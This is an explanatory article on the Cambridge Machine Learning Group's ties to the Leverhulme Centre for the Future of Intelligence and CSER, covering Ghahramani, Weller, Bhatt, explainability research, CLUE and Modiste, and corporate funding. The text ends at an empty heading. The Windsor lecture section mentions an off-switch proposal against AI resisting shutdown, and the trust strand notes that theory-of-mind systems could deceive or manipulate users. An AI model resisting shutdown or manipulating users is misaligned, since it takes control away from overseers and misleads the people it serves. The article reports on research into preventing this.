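# The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's ties to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

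## Zoubin Ghahramani and the founding of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2012 to 2016

The Machine Learning Group (MLG) is part of the Department of Engineering at the University of Cambridge. Since 2015, several of its members have held posts in, received funding from or written papers with two other Cambridge bodies, which study the effects and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI): the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The first of these ties began when Zoubin Ghahramani, the professor who led the group, became CFI's founding deputy director.

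The MLG belongs to the department's Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL). Under Ghahramani it had about 30 researchers, according to an undated University of Cambridge biography. The group specialises in probabilistic machine learning, in which a model starts with many possible explanations of the data, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities as more data come in. Each prediction therefore includes an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Ghahramani's departmental profile, the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, says he works mainly on the mathematics and algorithms behind such methods, with applications in biology, finance and recommender systems.

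CSER is the older of the two centres. Huw Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, founded it in 2012 with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They wanted to study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and find ways to reduce them. They announced the centre before they had premises or long-term funding. Nine months later its acting manager reported, in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study*, that the University's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) would host it, that a gift from Tallinn was paying the start-up costs, and that a large bid to the European Research Council was still under review. According to CSER's *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, three months before the University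 announced CFI.

CFI studies the nature, ethics and impact of AI. Its members come from an unusually wide range of fields. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a University of Cambridge page for donors, lists machine learning and engineering alongside literary studies and design. CFI opened in October 2016, with Price as its first academic director.

### How CFI came about

CFI grew out of CSER. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had invited bids for new research centres and asked for "bold, disruptive thinking". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, helped to develop Cambridge's proposal. Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures* credits CSER and CRASSH with pivotal roles in the bid, which was one of four to succeed. In December 2015 the University of Cambridge announced the £10 million grant, meant to last ten years, in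 *The future of intelligence*. Price was named director, and the centre had partners at the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Its collaborators included Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley.

Price had co-founded CSER and now directed CFI, so the two centres could easily be confused. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), published on the day of the announcement, described CFI as a "stand-alone centre" that would collaborate extensively with CSER. CSER has since counted the launch of CFI among its own achievements. This is historically fair but can mislead, because a post at CFI does not include a post at CSER, even though the centres had founders and advisers in common.

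The centres also differed in scope. CSER studies many dangers, including climate change, disease and warfare, because they might lead to extinction or collapse. CFI studied all the consequences of a single technology, AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that it would build on CSER's work on high-level AI but set those worries in a wider context, with themes such as different kinds of intelligence, responsible development and autonomous weapons. On the eve of the launch, the University of Cambridge (2016) called CFI the first centre of its kind to examine "both risks and benefits, short and long term".

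CFI's first projects reflected its wider brief. It planned seven for its opening three years, and the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* named four of them: science, value and the future of intelligence; policy and responsible innovation; the prospects for regulating autonomous weapons; and trust and transparency. The last, on whether people can understand and rely on the algorithms already in use, would have been out of place in a centre for existential risk. It was also a subject to which an engineering group could contribute.

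### What Ghahramani brought, and why Price needed it

The University named Ghahramani deputy director in the December announcement. The MLG posted the news on its site on 4 January 2016, in the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016), with the same statement from him. He said that progress had been fast and that machines had come close to human ability at many tasks, including recognising images, translating and driving. He said people therefore needed to understand where the field was going and make sure that it continued to benefit humanity. He thought this would require computer scientists to work with philosophers and with social and cognitive scientists.

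Ghahramani's statement differs in tone from the rest of the announcement. The University opened with the prospect of human-level AI within the century and of machines that might become much more intelligent than people. Ghahramani didn't mention either prospect, or extinction. He based his case for the centre on what machines could already do, and his phrasing implies that he thought the research was doing good and ought to continue. His acceptance of the office did not amount to an endorsement of CSER's more alarming concerns, but a short statement in a press release is not a full account of his views.

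Ghahramani described the whole mathematics of machine learning as a framework for understanding uncertainty in *Computer says YES (but is it right?)*, an article in the Cambridge engineering department's spring 2017 newsletter. A learner, whether a baby hearing a language or a scientist with a new data set, starts out very unsure and becomes more certain as the data accumulate. Ghahramani wanted machines that make decisions to show how certain they are and to alert their users when they are unsure. One way to do this is to add a calibration stage, in which the system tests its own certainty. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 per cent of the predictions given a probability of 80 per cent turn out to be right.

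His group had already built a tool in this spirit, the Automatic Statistician, helped by a $750,000 award from Google in 2013. The program searches a data set for statistically significant patterns and writes a readable report on what it found and how certain the result is. Ghahramani offered it as a partial answer to the "black box" problem, the difficulty of knowing what goes on inside a learning system. He argued that trust would be less of an issue if the process behind a decision were more transparent.

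Measuring uncertainty and explaining a decision are separate tasks, but the article conflates them. A perfectly calibrated diagnostic program might give a patient a 60 per cent chance of having a disease without the doctor knowing which symptoms led to that figure. The MLG had deep experience in measuring uncertainty. Explanation needed other methods and fell largely to CFI's trust and transparency project, led by Adrian Weller, another member of the group.

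Neither Price nor the University said at the time why he chose a machine learning professor as his deputy, but his own description of the centre suggests a reason. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price wrote that CFI's mission was to build a community of researchers "with strong links to technologists and the policy world". Some of its projects had a strong technical focus, and he mentioned the problems of aligning AI reliably with human values and making machine learning systems fair, trustworthy and interpretable. A philosopher could frame these problems but would have had great difficulty testing solutions to them.

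CFI's position within the University increased the need. The School of Arts and Humanities hosted CFI, whose best-known AI researcher, Russell, worked in California. Ghahramani worked in Cambridge, where he led a large group that built learning algorithms. His standing probably counted too. He had become a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2015 and had chaired the main international conferences in his field, so his involvement could reassure technical researchers who might otherwise have dismissed CFI as a place to debate science fiction.

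### The launch of October 2016

Ghahramani's only documented public act as deputy director was to introduce the physicist Stephen Hawking's speech at the launch on 19 October 2016. The MLG recorded this a week later in the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). Hawking, who also sat on CSER's advisory board, saw no deep difference between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can, and argued that computers could therefore in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. He hoped that this would help to end disease and poverty and to undo some of the damage of industrialisation. He also feared autonomous weapons, new means for a few people to oppress the many, economic disruption and, later on, an AI with a will of its own that conflicts with ours. He said he wanted the research because nobody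 yet knew whether the outcome would be good or bad.

Margaret Boden, an AI pioneer from the University of Sussex and one of CFI's advisers, thought instead that people who used AI uncritically would run into grave trouble because of its limitations. Her view is closer to Ghahramani's worry about machines that do not report their own uncertainty. The University published Hawking's speech in full but not Ghahramani's introduction to it, so it is not known where Ghahramani placed the centre between these two views that evening.

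The rest of his work for CFI is equally hard to trace. The University's announcements don't describe the deputy director's duties or list him as the leader of any of the first projects.

### His industry posts and the end of the deputy directorship

Ghahramani gained a second employer within two months of the launch, when Uber, the ride-hailing company, bought Geometric Intelligence, a start-up he had co-founded, in December 2016. Uber later made him its chief scientist. It announced that he would join the company in San Francisco, oversee its AI laboratory and lead its machine learning strategy. He kept his Cambridge chair. In one respect the move made him even more the kind of technologist Price wanted links with. But Uber was developing self-driving cars, which the department's newsletter had just presented as a test of whether people can trust machines. A senior job on another continent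 must also have left him less time for CFI.

He did not give up the deputy directorship straight away. The latest dated evidence that he held it is O'Reilly's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, from the programme of an AI conference in New York in spring 2018, which lists him as both chief scientist at Uber and deputy director of CFI. Two undated Cambridge biographies also list him in the post. They are the CBL biography, one version of which gives the title as "Deputy Academic Director", and the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, written for the Cambridge branch of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Both have him at Uber, which he left for Google in 2020, so neither can safely count as evidence for any later date.

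Later profiles of Ghahramani omit the title. Google Research's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, which dates from 2021 or later because it includes a prize he won that year, lists his former directorship at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, but no position at CFI. He ran Google Brain, the company's main AI research team, until it merged with DeepMind in 2023. The University of Cambridge's current profile, also titled *Zoubin Ghahramani*, lists only his professorship, his college fellowship and his post as a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. CFI seems to have dropped the position, since its staff page lists a director and several associate directors but no deputy.

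The evidence suggests that Ghahramani was deputy director from December 2015 until at least May 2018 and had probably stopped by the early 2020s. No announcement of his departure has been found. He may well have left when he moved to Google in 2020, or in October 2021, when, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*, Price stepped down as academic director. The evidence does not settle when he left. A biography that omits CFI is weak evidence that he had left, since Uber's announcement also omitted it while he was still deputy director.

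Ghahramani almost certainly never held a role at CSER. His name is missing from a list of staff, affiliates, alumni and advisers that CSER published under its previous director, Matthew Connelly. The list is not conclusive, because it evidently leaves out former advisers. Russell is also missing from it, although CSER's *Advisory board additions* shows that he joined the board. Ghahramani's own biographies are better evidence. The CBL one names six companies and laboratories that he advised but does not mention CSER. The group's link to CSER is through David Krueger, whom CSER listed as a research affiliate.

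### Four kinds of link

These ties fall into four kinds, which are evidence of different things. One is a named position in running a centre, such as Ghahramani's deputy directorship. It shows that the centre wanted the person's judgement or name, but not how much work the person did there.

A funded post is a job that a centre at least partly pays for. Price wrote that most CFI projects employed at least one postdoctoral researcher, and a salary is good evidence that somebody spent time on the work. An affiliation is a much weaker tie, since the centre lists a researcher employed elsewhere and need not fund them or share any research with them.

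A joint paper has authors from both sides, which anyone can check. But one author with two affiliations can make a paper look like a collaboration between institutions. A researcher can have several of these links at once, but the evidence on Ghahramani supports only the claim that he held a formal position.

### The centres in 2026

Since 2023, CFI and CSER have both been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), along with the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. Stephen Cave is CFI's academic director. Rachel Adams leads CFI as executive director while he co-directs ITH, according to ITH's *Dr Rachel Adams*. The University had advertised her job as part-time cover for one year from January 2026. CSER's director is S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who took over in March 2025, according to ITH's *Sonja Amadae*. Oxford is no longer a CFI partner site,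 which leaves Imperial and Berkeley.

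## Adrian Weller's project on trust and transparency, from 2016

Adrian Weller held senior posts in finance before moving into machine learning. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge, and in 2014 he completed a doctorate in computer science at Columbia University. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Adrian Weller*, his thesis dealt with inference in graphical models, which map how variables depend on one another so that a program can calculate probabilities. He then joined the MLG, where Ghahramani advised him. In an early biography from the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment, ethics comes late in the list of his other interests, between time series analysis and music.

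When CFI opened in October 2016, Weller was an executive fellow there and led its Trust and Transparency project. The University of Cambridge described the project at the time as part of his general interest in the social implications of AI. CFI did not publish its reasons for choosing him, but he most likely came to the role through Ghahramani, his adviser and the centre's deputy director. Weller also had some contact with people worried about the long-term dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such dangers, mentions in its profile *Adrian Weller* that he attended its safety workshops in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar in California.

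Trust and Transparency is now part of a wider programme that Weller directs. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI: Trust and society* lists four other projects in the programme, on medical "black boxes", the ethics of algorithms and data, faith and AI, and decision theory. Weller is an engineer, and several members of the programme are philosophers, including Price, who had set out to build this kind of mixed group.

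Weller was still a CFI programme director in 2026, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Adrian Weller* in May and a University of Cambridge biography in July. He is also Director of Research in Machine Learning in the Department of Engineering, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Adrian Weller*, and leads work on safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute. *Adrian Weller*, a biography from the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), lists him as an adviser to CSER but does not describe the advice. This role gives the MLG a second link to CSER, besides Krueger's.

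### The project's three strands

The Trust & Technology Initiative's *AI trust & transparency with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* sets out the project's plan under the headings of transparency, reliability and trustworthiness.

The work on transparency addresses the "black box" problem, which is particularly hard in neural networks and other systems that learn a task for themselves. In his *Elson Ethics Lecture* at St George's Chapel in Windsor, Weller (2018) described a program that other researchers had trained to tell huskies from wolves. When it labelled one husky a wolf, the researchers used a second program to highlight the parts of the picture that had most influenced the decision, and it highlighted the snow. Nearly all the wolves in the training pictures had stood on snow, and the huskies had not. Testing the program on more pictures from the same collection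 would have missed the fault, but Weller pointed out that on an Arctic expedition it would have labelled every dog a wolf.

Reliability means performing well in conditions that differ from those in training. Weller showed his audience a video of a stop sign with a few strips of black and white tape stuck on it. An image recognition system read the sign as a speed limit of 45 until the car was too close to stop. The project planned to address such failures in two ways. Researchers might find learning methods whose accuracy they can prove mathematically, as engineers already do for some critical software. Or they might have the system monitor its surroundings, raise an alert when these no longer resemble anything it can handle, and switch to a fallback mode. Such a monitor would probably cope better with a snowstorm than with the tape, because the tape leaves the rest of the street looking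 normal.

The strand on trustworthiness is the most speculative. It starts from studies suggesting that people may need a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want, before they can trust with empathy. A self-driving car at a crossroads could use a similar ability to understand a driver who is beckoning it forward. But a system that can infer what people believe can also more easily deceive or manipulate them, as the project's plan acknowledged.

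At Windsor, Weller described one proposal for keeping such systems under control. Designers would prevent the system from ever becoming too sure of what its user wants. If the user reached for the off switch, the system would treat this as evidence that it had misjudged the user's wishes, and would not resist. The proposal depends on a machine measuring its own uncertainty, which was the MLG's speciality. In 2018, Weller thought that machines beyond human control were still far off, but he did not dismiss the worry. He argued that work on fairness, transparency and privacy was needed anyway and would probably help later.

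### Who needs an explanation

In *Challenges for Transparency*, a workshop paper he later retitled *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges*, Weller (2017) argued that people use the word "transparency" for quite different things, some of them harmful. He listed eight purposes that an explanation can serve. It can help developers find faults, give users a sense of how the system will behave in a new situation, and show society the system's strengths and limits. It can tell a person affected by a decision the reason for it, so that they can challenge it. It can also give regulators a detailed trail to follow when something goes wrong, and safety testers something to monitor. Finally, it can keep a user comfortable enough to stay or persuade the user to buy something, both of which mainly benefit the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system into use.

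A refused loan, one of Weller's examples, is a good test of the argument. The applicant needs to know which facts counted against her and whether they are correct. The bank's model may have counted a debt she has already repaid, for example. This explanation is of little use to the developers, who need to know whether the model makes the same mistake across thousands of applications. A regulator investigating discrimination needs that wider pattern as well as the stored record of her case. The bank could not satisfy everyone by publishing the whole record, because the applicant would struggle to understand it. Weller noted that the more completely an explanation reflects the system, the harder it may be to follow.

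The bank also has an interest in the applicant accepting the refusal without complaint. Weller illustrated the danger that an empty explanation will placate people with a 1970s experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60 per cent of people let them in. When they said they were in a rush, 94 per cent did. When they said "because I have to make copies", which was true of everybody in the queue, 93 per cent still did. A bank that refuses an applicant "because your score was too low" gives much the same sort of reason. People may be harder to placate over a loan than over photocopying, so the experiment is better evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is.

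Weller's remedy is to require explanations to be faithful, meaning that they convey how the system works without hiding important details. He conceded that faithfulness is hard to define precisely. It may also not be enough, because a deployer can choose whichever faithful explanation suits it best. For example, a bank could truthfully mention the applicant's income but omit that her postcode also affected the decision.

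### When more transparency does harm

Even complete and accurate information can cause harm. If a bank published every detail of its model, applicants could learn to game it, and publishing the data as well would expose other customers' finances. Weller added that making all code and data public would remove a company's incentive to develop them.

His most striking case is Braess's paradox, in a version by the mathematician Frank Kelly. Six drivers cross a road network by either of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which delays every driver by ten units for each car on it, and a wide road, which delays them by fifty units plus one for each car. At first three cars take each route, so everyone's delay is 30 + 53 = 83 units. The drivers then learn of a link that joins the two narrow roads and takes ten units plus one for each car. The first driver to use it saves time. Others follow,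 the narrow roads fill up, and traffic settles with two cars on each of the three paths. Everyone's delay is now 92 units, and nobody can reduce theirs by changing route.

The arithmetic proves that true information can harm everyone who receives it, but not how often this happens. The harm also depends on the drivers getting in one another's way, whereas an applicant who learns why the bank refused her does not hinder anyone else. Weller's other theoretical case has a similar limit. In a computer simulation by the researchers Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, agents that could see one another's "tribe" evolved to cooperate within it and to cheat outsiders. This is a good reason to be cautious about revealing ethnicity to a decision-maker, but it does not justify withholding an explanation from the person whom the decision affects.

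So the argument is stronger against publishing everything than against explaining individual decisions, and Weller seems to have thought so too. Discussing COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts for American judges whether prisoners will reoffend, he held that a prisoner should at least receive an explanation of his own case, before asking whether there could be too much transparency.

Weller also warned against treating transparency as a goal in itself. At Windsor he asked whether people would rather have self-driving cars they understood that killed 100,000 people a year, or cars they did not understand that killed 1,000. He suggested that it might be wiser to work directly on safety. This works for cars, because anyone can count the deaths, but less well for loans, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank cannot check those refusals by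 their results, so the reasons behind them matter more.

### Posts, students and money

Weller was the sole author of the 2017 paper and listed the Department of Engineering, the Turing Institute and CFI as his affiliations. In the acknowledgements he thanked the Leverhulme Trust for support "via the CFI", and he did so again in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), which he wrote with twelve co-authors.

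The project also funded other researchers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) lists Tameem Adel as a postdoctoral researcher in Weller's programme from 2017 to 2020, and Umang Bhatt and Weiyang Liu as student fellows. It gives only a title for Liu. Bhatt states in his CV that he took his doctorate in the MLG from 2019 to 2023, with Weller as his adviser, on a CFI scholarship that DeepMind and the Leverhulme Trust fully funded. On his website, he credits the same two donors and says the support came through the Trust and Transparency project. His doctorate is therefore the best-documented link between the group and the centre.

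### The question of company funding

DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, builds the kind of system whose trustworthiness the project studies. Its interest in CFI dated back to at least October 2017, when it opened an ethics unit and planned to work with the centre. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) wrote for the company that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of their work.

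Critics think that such money compromises the research. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor quoted in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* (Williams, 2019), argued that a university "abdicates its central role" when a firm pays it to study the moral and political implications of that firm's core business. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had paid for health research to improve its image and find sympathetic academics. The New Statesman (2021) reported their claim that 58 per cent of the North American AI ethics academics they surveyed looked to large technology companies for money. This suggests that the practice is common, but it isn't evidence that the money changed anyone's findings.

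The replies on record mostly concern Oxford, where DeepMind paid for research on explainable algorithms. Williams found that two papers by researchers on that project did not acknowledge the company's money. The Oxford Internet Institute replied that only a small part of its funding came from business, that it kept to the highest standards of independence, and that the same researchers had since acknowledged the money in papers critical of the industry. Google said the academics it funds often publish work it disagrees with, and DeepMind called its gifts to Oxford "unrestricted donations".

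No comparable statement has come to light about the Cambridge scholarship, its size or its terms. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, written for a national research assessment, names the Leverhulme Trust and three other charities among CFI's funders but omits DeepMind. The omission may be innocent, since the list is not exhaustive and the document covers only work by philosophers. Bhatt has disclosed the money.

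Weller's argument shows little sign of a sponsor's influence. He published it two years before Bhatt's scholarship began, acknowledged no company money, and used Amazon's recommendations to show how an explanation can serve the seller. At Windsor he said that companies show people what they will click on, at the expense of their long-term interests. A critic could reply that his doubts about full disclosure suit firms that want to keep their code private. The harder problem is that a donor can influence which questions researchers study without changing their answers, and disclosing the funding does not prevent this.

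The ties to Google have since grown closer. In April 2026 Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported that the company had appointed Henry Shevlin, an associate director of CFI. Google has also given CHIA an unrestricted grant, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge and Google partner to facilitate AI research*.

### Bhatt's return to Cambridge

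Bhatt left for New York University in 2023 and came back in 2025 as an assistant professor in trustworthy AI at CHIA. CHIA and CFI are both centres within the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Bhatt and Weller are to supervise a doctoral student together.

Sources disagree about whether Bhatt still works at Cambridge. A 2026 profile from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi lists him as an "affiliated" assistant professor and describes his Cambridge post as past. But his King's College, Cambridge page still listed the post as current in late May 2026, as do his CHIA page and his own website, where he names four incoming doctoral students at Cambridge. "Affiliated" may mean that he also holds a post elsewhere, since MBZUAI gives the same title to Serghei Mangul, a biologist whom it describes as still serving at the University of Southern California.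 Bhatt most probably holds both posts, although he may have left Cambridge after May 2026.

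## What the research on explanations found

Weller had listed eight purposes that an explanation can serve, but his list did not show which of them organisations pursued in practice. In 2019 he and Bhatt, who was starting his doctorate, joined eight other researchers to find out. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. It found that explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the models.

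### Who receives the explanations

Fiddler Labs, where one of the authors worked, led about twenty of the interviews, all with data scientists in technology and finance. Their teams did not yet use explanation methods, and the interviews covered what those teams needed. The main findings come from separate interviews with about thirty people from roughly twenty organisations about how those organisations used explanations. About a third of these people were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies.

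The most popular method was feature importance, which scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. Organisations usually calculated the scores from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice everyone uses approximations.

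The paper lists eight uses of explanations in a table. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. None went to the borrower, the policyholder or the person whose post the moderator was judging.

Two cases suggest why. A company that reads drivers' facial expressions found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. This is the same sort of fault as the snow behind Weller's husky, and an engineer who sees it can try to correct it. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow to be practical. When the insurer ran it anyway, many of the customers it picked out were extreme cases who influenced everybody's premium but were unlike other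 customers. The explanation was no use to drivers, even if it was true to the model.

The interviewees gave other reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Some feared that explanations would leak private training data. Experts in the field often disagreed with the explanations, because models pick up patterns with no causal basis. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted an explanation for. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted the idea, but that it sometimes became a box to tick.

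The sample was small and far from random. Most of the organisations using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry, so they were probably keener on explanations than most. Since even they rarely showed explanations to the public, other organisations probably did so less. The Partnership, which employed two of the authors, concluded in *XAI in Practice* that the methods were "not yet up to the task" of improving transparency and accountability for people outside the organisation.

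This is a problem for anyone who hopes that transparency will earn public trust. An explanation that only a bank's engineers see can help them make the bank's model better and more trustworthy, but a loan applicant cannot tell whether it has, and must take the bank's word that anyone looked. Showing her what the engineers see might not help either. One firm that explains credit models could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", and hoped to show them to borrowers one day. But a borrower could not change her age, and the figure would not tell her whether the decision was fair.

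CFI deserves some credit for this study, because Bhatt and Weller both listed the centre as an affiliation and acknowledged funding that came through it. The other eight authors worked for companies, American universities or the Partnership.

### How CLUE explains a model's doubts

Bhatt and Weller next developed their own method with three other Cambridge researchers. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) connected the two tasks that Ghahramani had conflated, measuring uncertainty and explaining a decision. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), explains why a model is uncertain. They reasoned that when a model is close to guessing, chance events in its training may have decided the prediction, so an explanation of the prediction means little and an explanation of the uncertainty is more useful.

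CLUE needs a model that can estimate the uncertainty in its predictions, so the authors used Bayesian neural networks. An ordinary network learns one value for each weight, while a Bayesian network keeps many plausible values and averages the resulting predictions. Some of the uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as when people with identical records behave differently. The rest comes from inputs unlike anything in the training data, and more data can reduce that part.

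For a classifier, the authors measured doubt by predictive entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives class k. The entropy is zero when the model is certain. With two classes, it reaches its maximum, 0.693, when each has probability 0.5.

CLUE then looks for the smallest change to the input that would make the model certain. The obvious approach is to adjust the features directly, but this tends to produce nonsense. As the authors put it, there is little use in telling someone that they would have got a loan if their age had been −10. CLUE avoids such results with a variational autoencoder, a generative model made of two networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder turns a code back into a realistic input. The search goes as follows:

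1. The encoder converts the original input, x₀, into a code, z.
2. The decoder turns z into a new input, x(z).
3. The classifier makes a prediction for x(z), which gives its entropy.
4. The program adds the distance between x(z) and x₀ to the entropy.
5. It adjusts z slightly to lower this total and returns to step 2. It stops when the total has almost ceased to fall, or after 35 rounds.

In symbols, the program minimises

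L(z) = H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

where y is the predicted class and d is the distance. In the main experiments, d was the sum of the changes to all the features, multiplied by a weight. The authors chose the weight so that entropy and distance would be of similar size. The explanation is the difference between the original input and the version that the search ends on.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a bank's model makes an uncertain prediction about whether an applicant will repay, and the search finds two altered versions of her application.

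| Version | Class probabilities | Entropy | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Candidate A | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| Candidate B | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.6 | 0.656 |

Candidate A wins. The model's prediction is more certain for candidate B, but B differs too much from the real application. If the bank halved the weight on distance, however, B would win with a total of 0.356, against 0.425 for A.

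The entropy is also the same whether the model assigns a 90 per cent probability to the applicant repaying or to her defaulting. Because CLUE searches for certainty rather than approval, it may settle on a version of her application that the bank would confidently refuse, which would be poor advice for her. CLUE's explanations suit an engineer, who might learn that the model is uncertain about young applicants because the training data contained few of them, or a doctor, who could look more closely at the symptoms flagged as unusual.

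### The test of CLUE

The researchers tested CLUE on forty machine learning graduate students, in four groups of ten. Each student answered 18 questions, half on law school records and half on data from COMPAS, the reoffending program that Weller had discussed. Each question showed a case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about. The student then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third case. The groups differed only in how the certain case was chosen.

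Students who saw cases made by CLUE were right on 148 of their 180 answers, or 82.22 per cent. The figure was 62.22 per cent when other people had picked the certain case and 61.67 per cent when the authors had drawn it at random. Local sensitivity, a simpler method that changes the input by one step in whatever direction reduces the uncertainty fastest, did worse than random selection. Students who saw its cases were right 52.78 per cent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin.

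The gap between CLUE and the rest is large. The authors conceded that their design might violate an assumption of their statistical tests, but they judged the result too strong for this to matter. A more serious limit is that the students predicted a model's uncertainty and made no decisions of their own, so the result doesn't show that CLUE helps anyone to decide better or to trust a model the right amount. The students also stood in for engineers, who, according to the interviews, already received most of the explanations.

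CLUE can also mislead. With a weak autoencoder, it highlighted details that the autoencoder could not reproduce and that had nothing to do with the classifier's uncertainty. Such an explanation is unfaithful in Weller's sense. A stronger autoencoder reduced the problem. In the computational tests, a rival method outperformed CLUE on the law school records, which have only four features, but did worse on images of handwritten digits, which have 784.

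A single input can also have several good explanations. CLUE finds different ones when its search starts from slightly different codes, and a follow-up, *δ-CLUE* (2021), produced diverse sets of them.

CLUE is best described as an MLG method, and CFI's part in it was financial. None of the five authors listed CFI as an affiliation, and only Bhatt and Weller acknowledged its support. Adel, whom CFI employed on Weller's programme until 2020, did not mention it. The code is in the MLG's public repository.

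### Warranted trust and overreliance

In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) reviewed research on people who work with automated advice and asked whether explanations lead them to trust a system the right amount. They described two opposite failures. In "opposition", a person distrusts the system so much that she rejects good advice. In "loafing", she stops checking and accepts bad advice. They called the ideal state between the two "algorithmic vigilance". On this view, an explanation does harm if it makes a user more confident in a faulty system.

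Too much information can overload people, so that they accept a model's mistakes, while a confusing explanation can put them off a good model. *Zerilli2022TransparencyModulates*, a set of reading notes, quotes a passage from the review on both effects. The reviewers thought that explanation was only one form of transparency and perhaps not the most useful. Users might gain more from knowing how often a system is right, how confident it is in each answer, or which tasks they should keep for themselves. Some control also helps, because people will go on using a forecast that has sometimes been wrong if they can adjust it, even slightly.

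Showing a system's confidence helps people only if that confidence is justified. A system that is sure of its mistakes will mislead people more when it reports how sure it is. In some experiments, a stated level of confidence was enough to improve people's decisions, but in others it made no overall difference, and information about the system's reasoning helped more. The reviewers questioned how well results in this field apply to real work.

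They predicted that reducing people's aversion to algorithms would matter more in the longer term than restraining their enthusiasm. That prediction now looks doubtful.

Bhatt and Weller credited CFI for this paper. Zerilli had a separate grant from the Leverhulme Trust, so his work on it is not evidence of a link with the centre.

### Choosing when to show the AI

In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Bhatt covers the interviews and CLUE, then turns from explaining models to the question of when a person should see a model's output at all. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues developed a tool called Modiste to answer that question in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), which appeared at a major AI conference in 2025.

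Modiste begins with no data about its user. For each case, it either selects a form of support, such as a model's prediction or the combined opinion of several people, or offers none. The user decides, and Modiste records whether she was right. For each new case, it finds the most similar earlier cases and uses them to estimate how often she errs with each option. It then selects the option with the lowest estimated error, while giving some preference to those it has seldom tried.

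Eighty people tested Modiste, and thirty of them each classified 100 pictures of animals. The authors corrupted some of the information so that the model was reliable on deer and cats, and the human consensus was reliable on horses and frogs. By the last ten pictures, people using the better version of Modiste made significantly fewer mistakes than those who always had the same support. The result is encouraging, but only five people used each version, and the authors designed the task so that no single form of support would work throughout.

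The other fifty answered 60 questions each on computer science, biology, American foreign policy and elementary mathematics, some of them with help from a large language model. In this more natural test, most people did better with the model, and Modiste's personal tailoring did no better on average than showing the model every time. Modiste did learn to withhold the model from many people on mathematics questions, particularly from those who were good at the subject. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, and its weakness at elementary mathematics was specific to that generation of models.

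Modiste also depends on quick feedback. After every question, participants learned whether they and the model had been right. A bank would get no such feedback on loans it refused. Hiding a model prevents a user from over-relying on it in that case, but doesn't help her judge the advice she does see. The authors warned that blind reliance remained a problem.

Bhatt and Weller acknowledged CFI in this paper too. By the time it appeared, Bhatt's listed affiliations were New York University and the Alan Turing Institute.

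### Overreliance on language models

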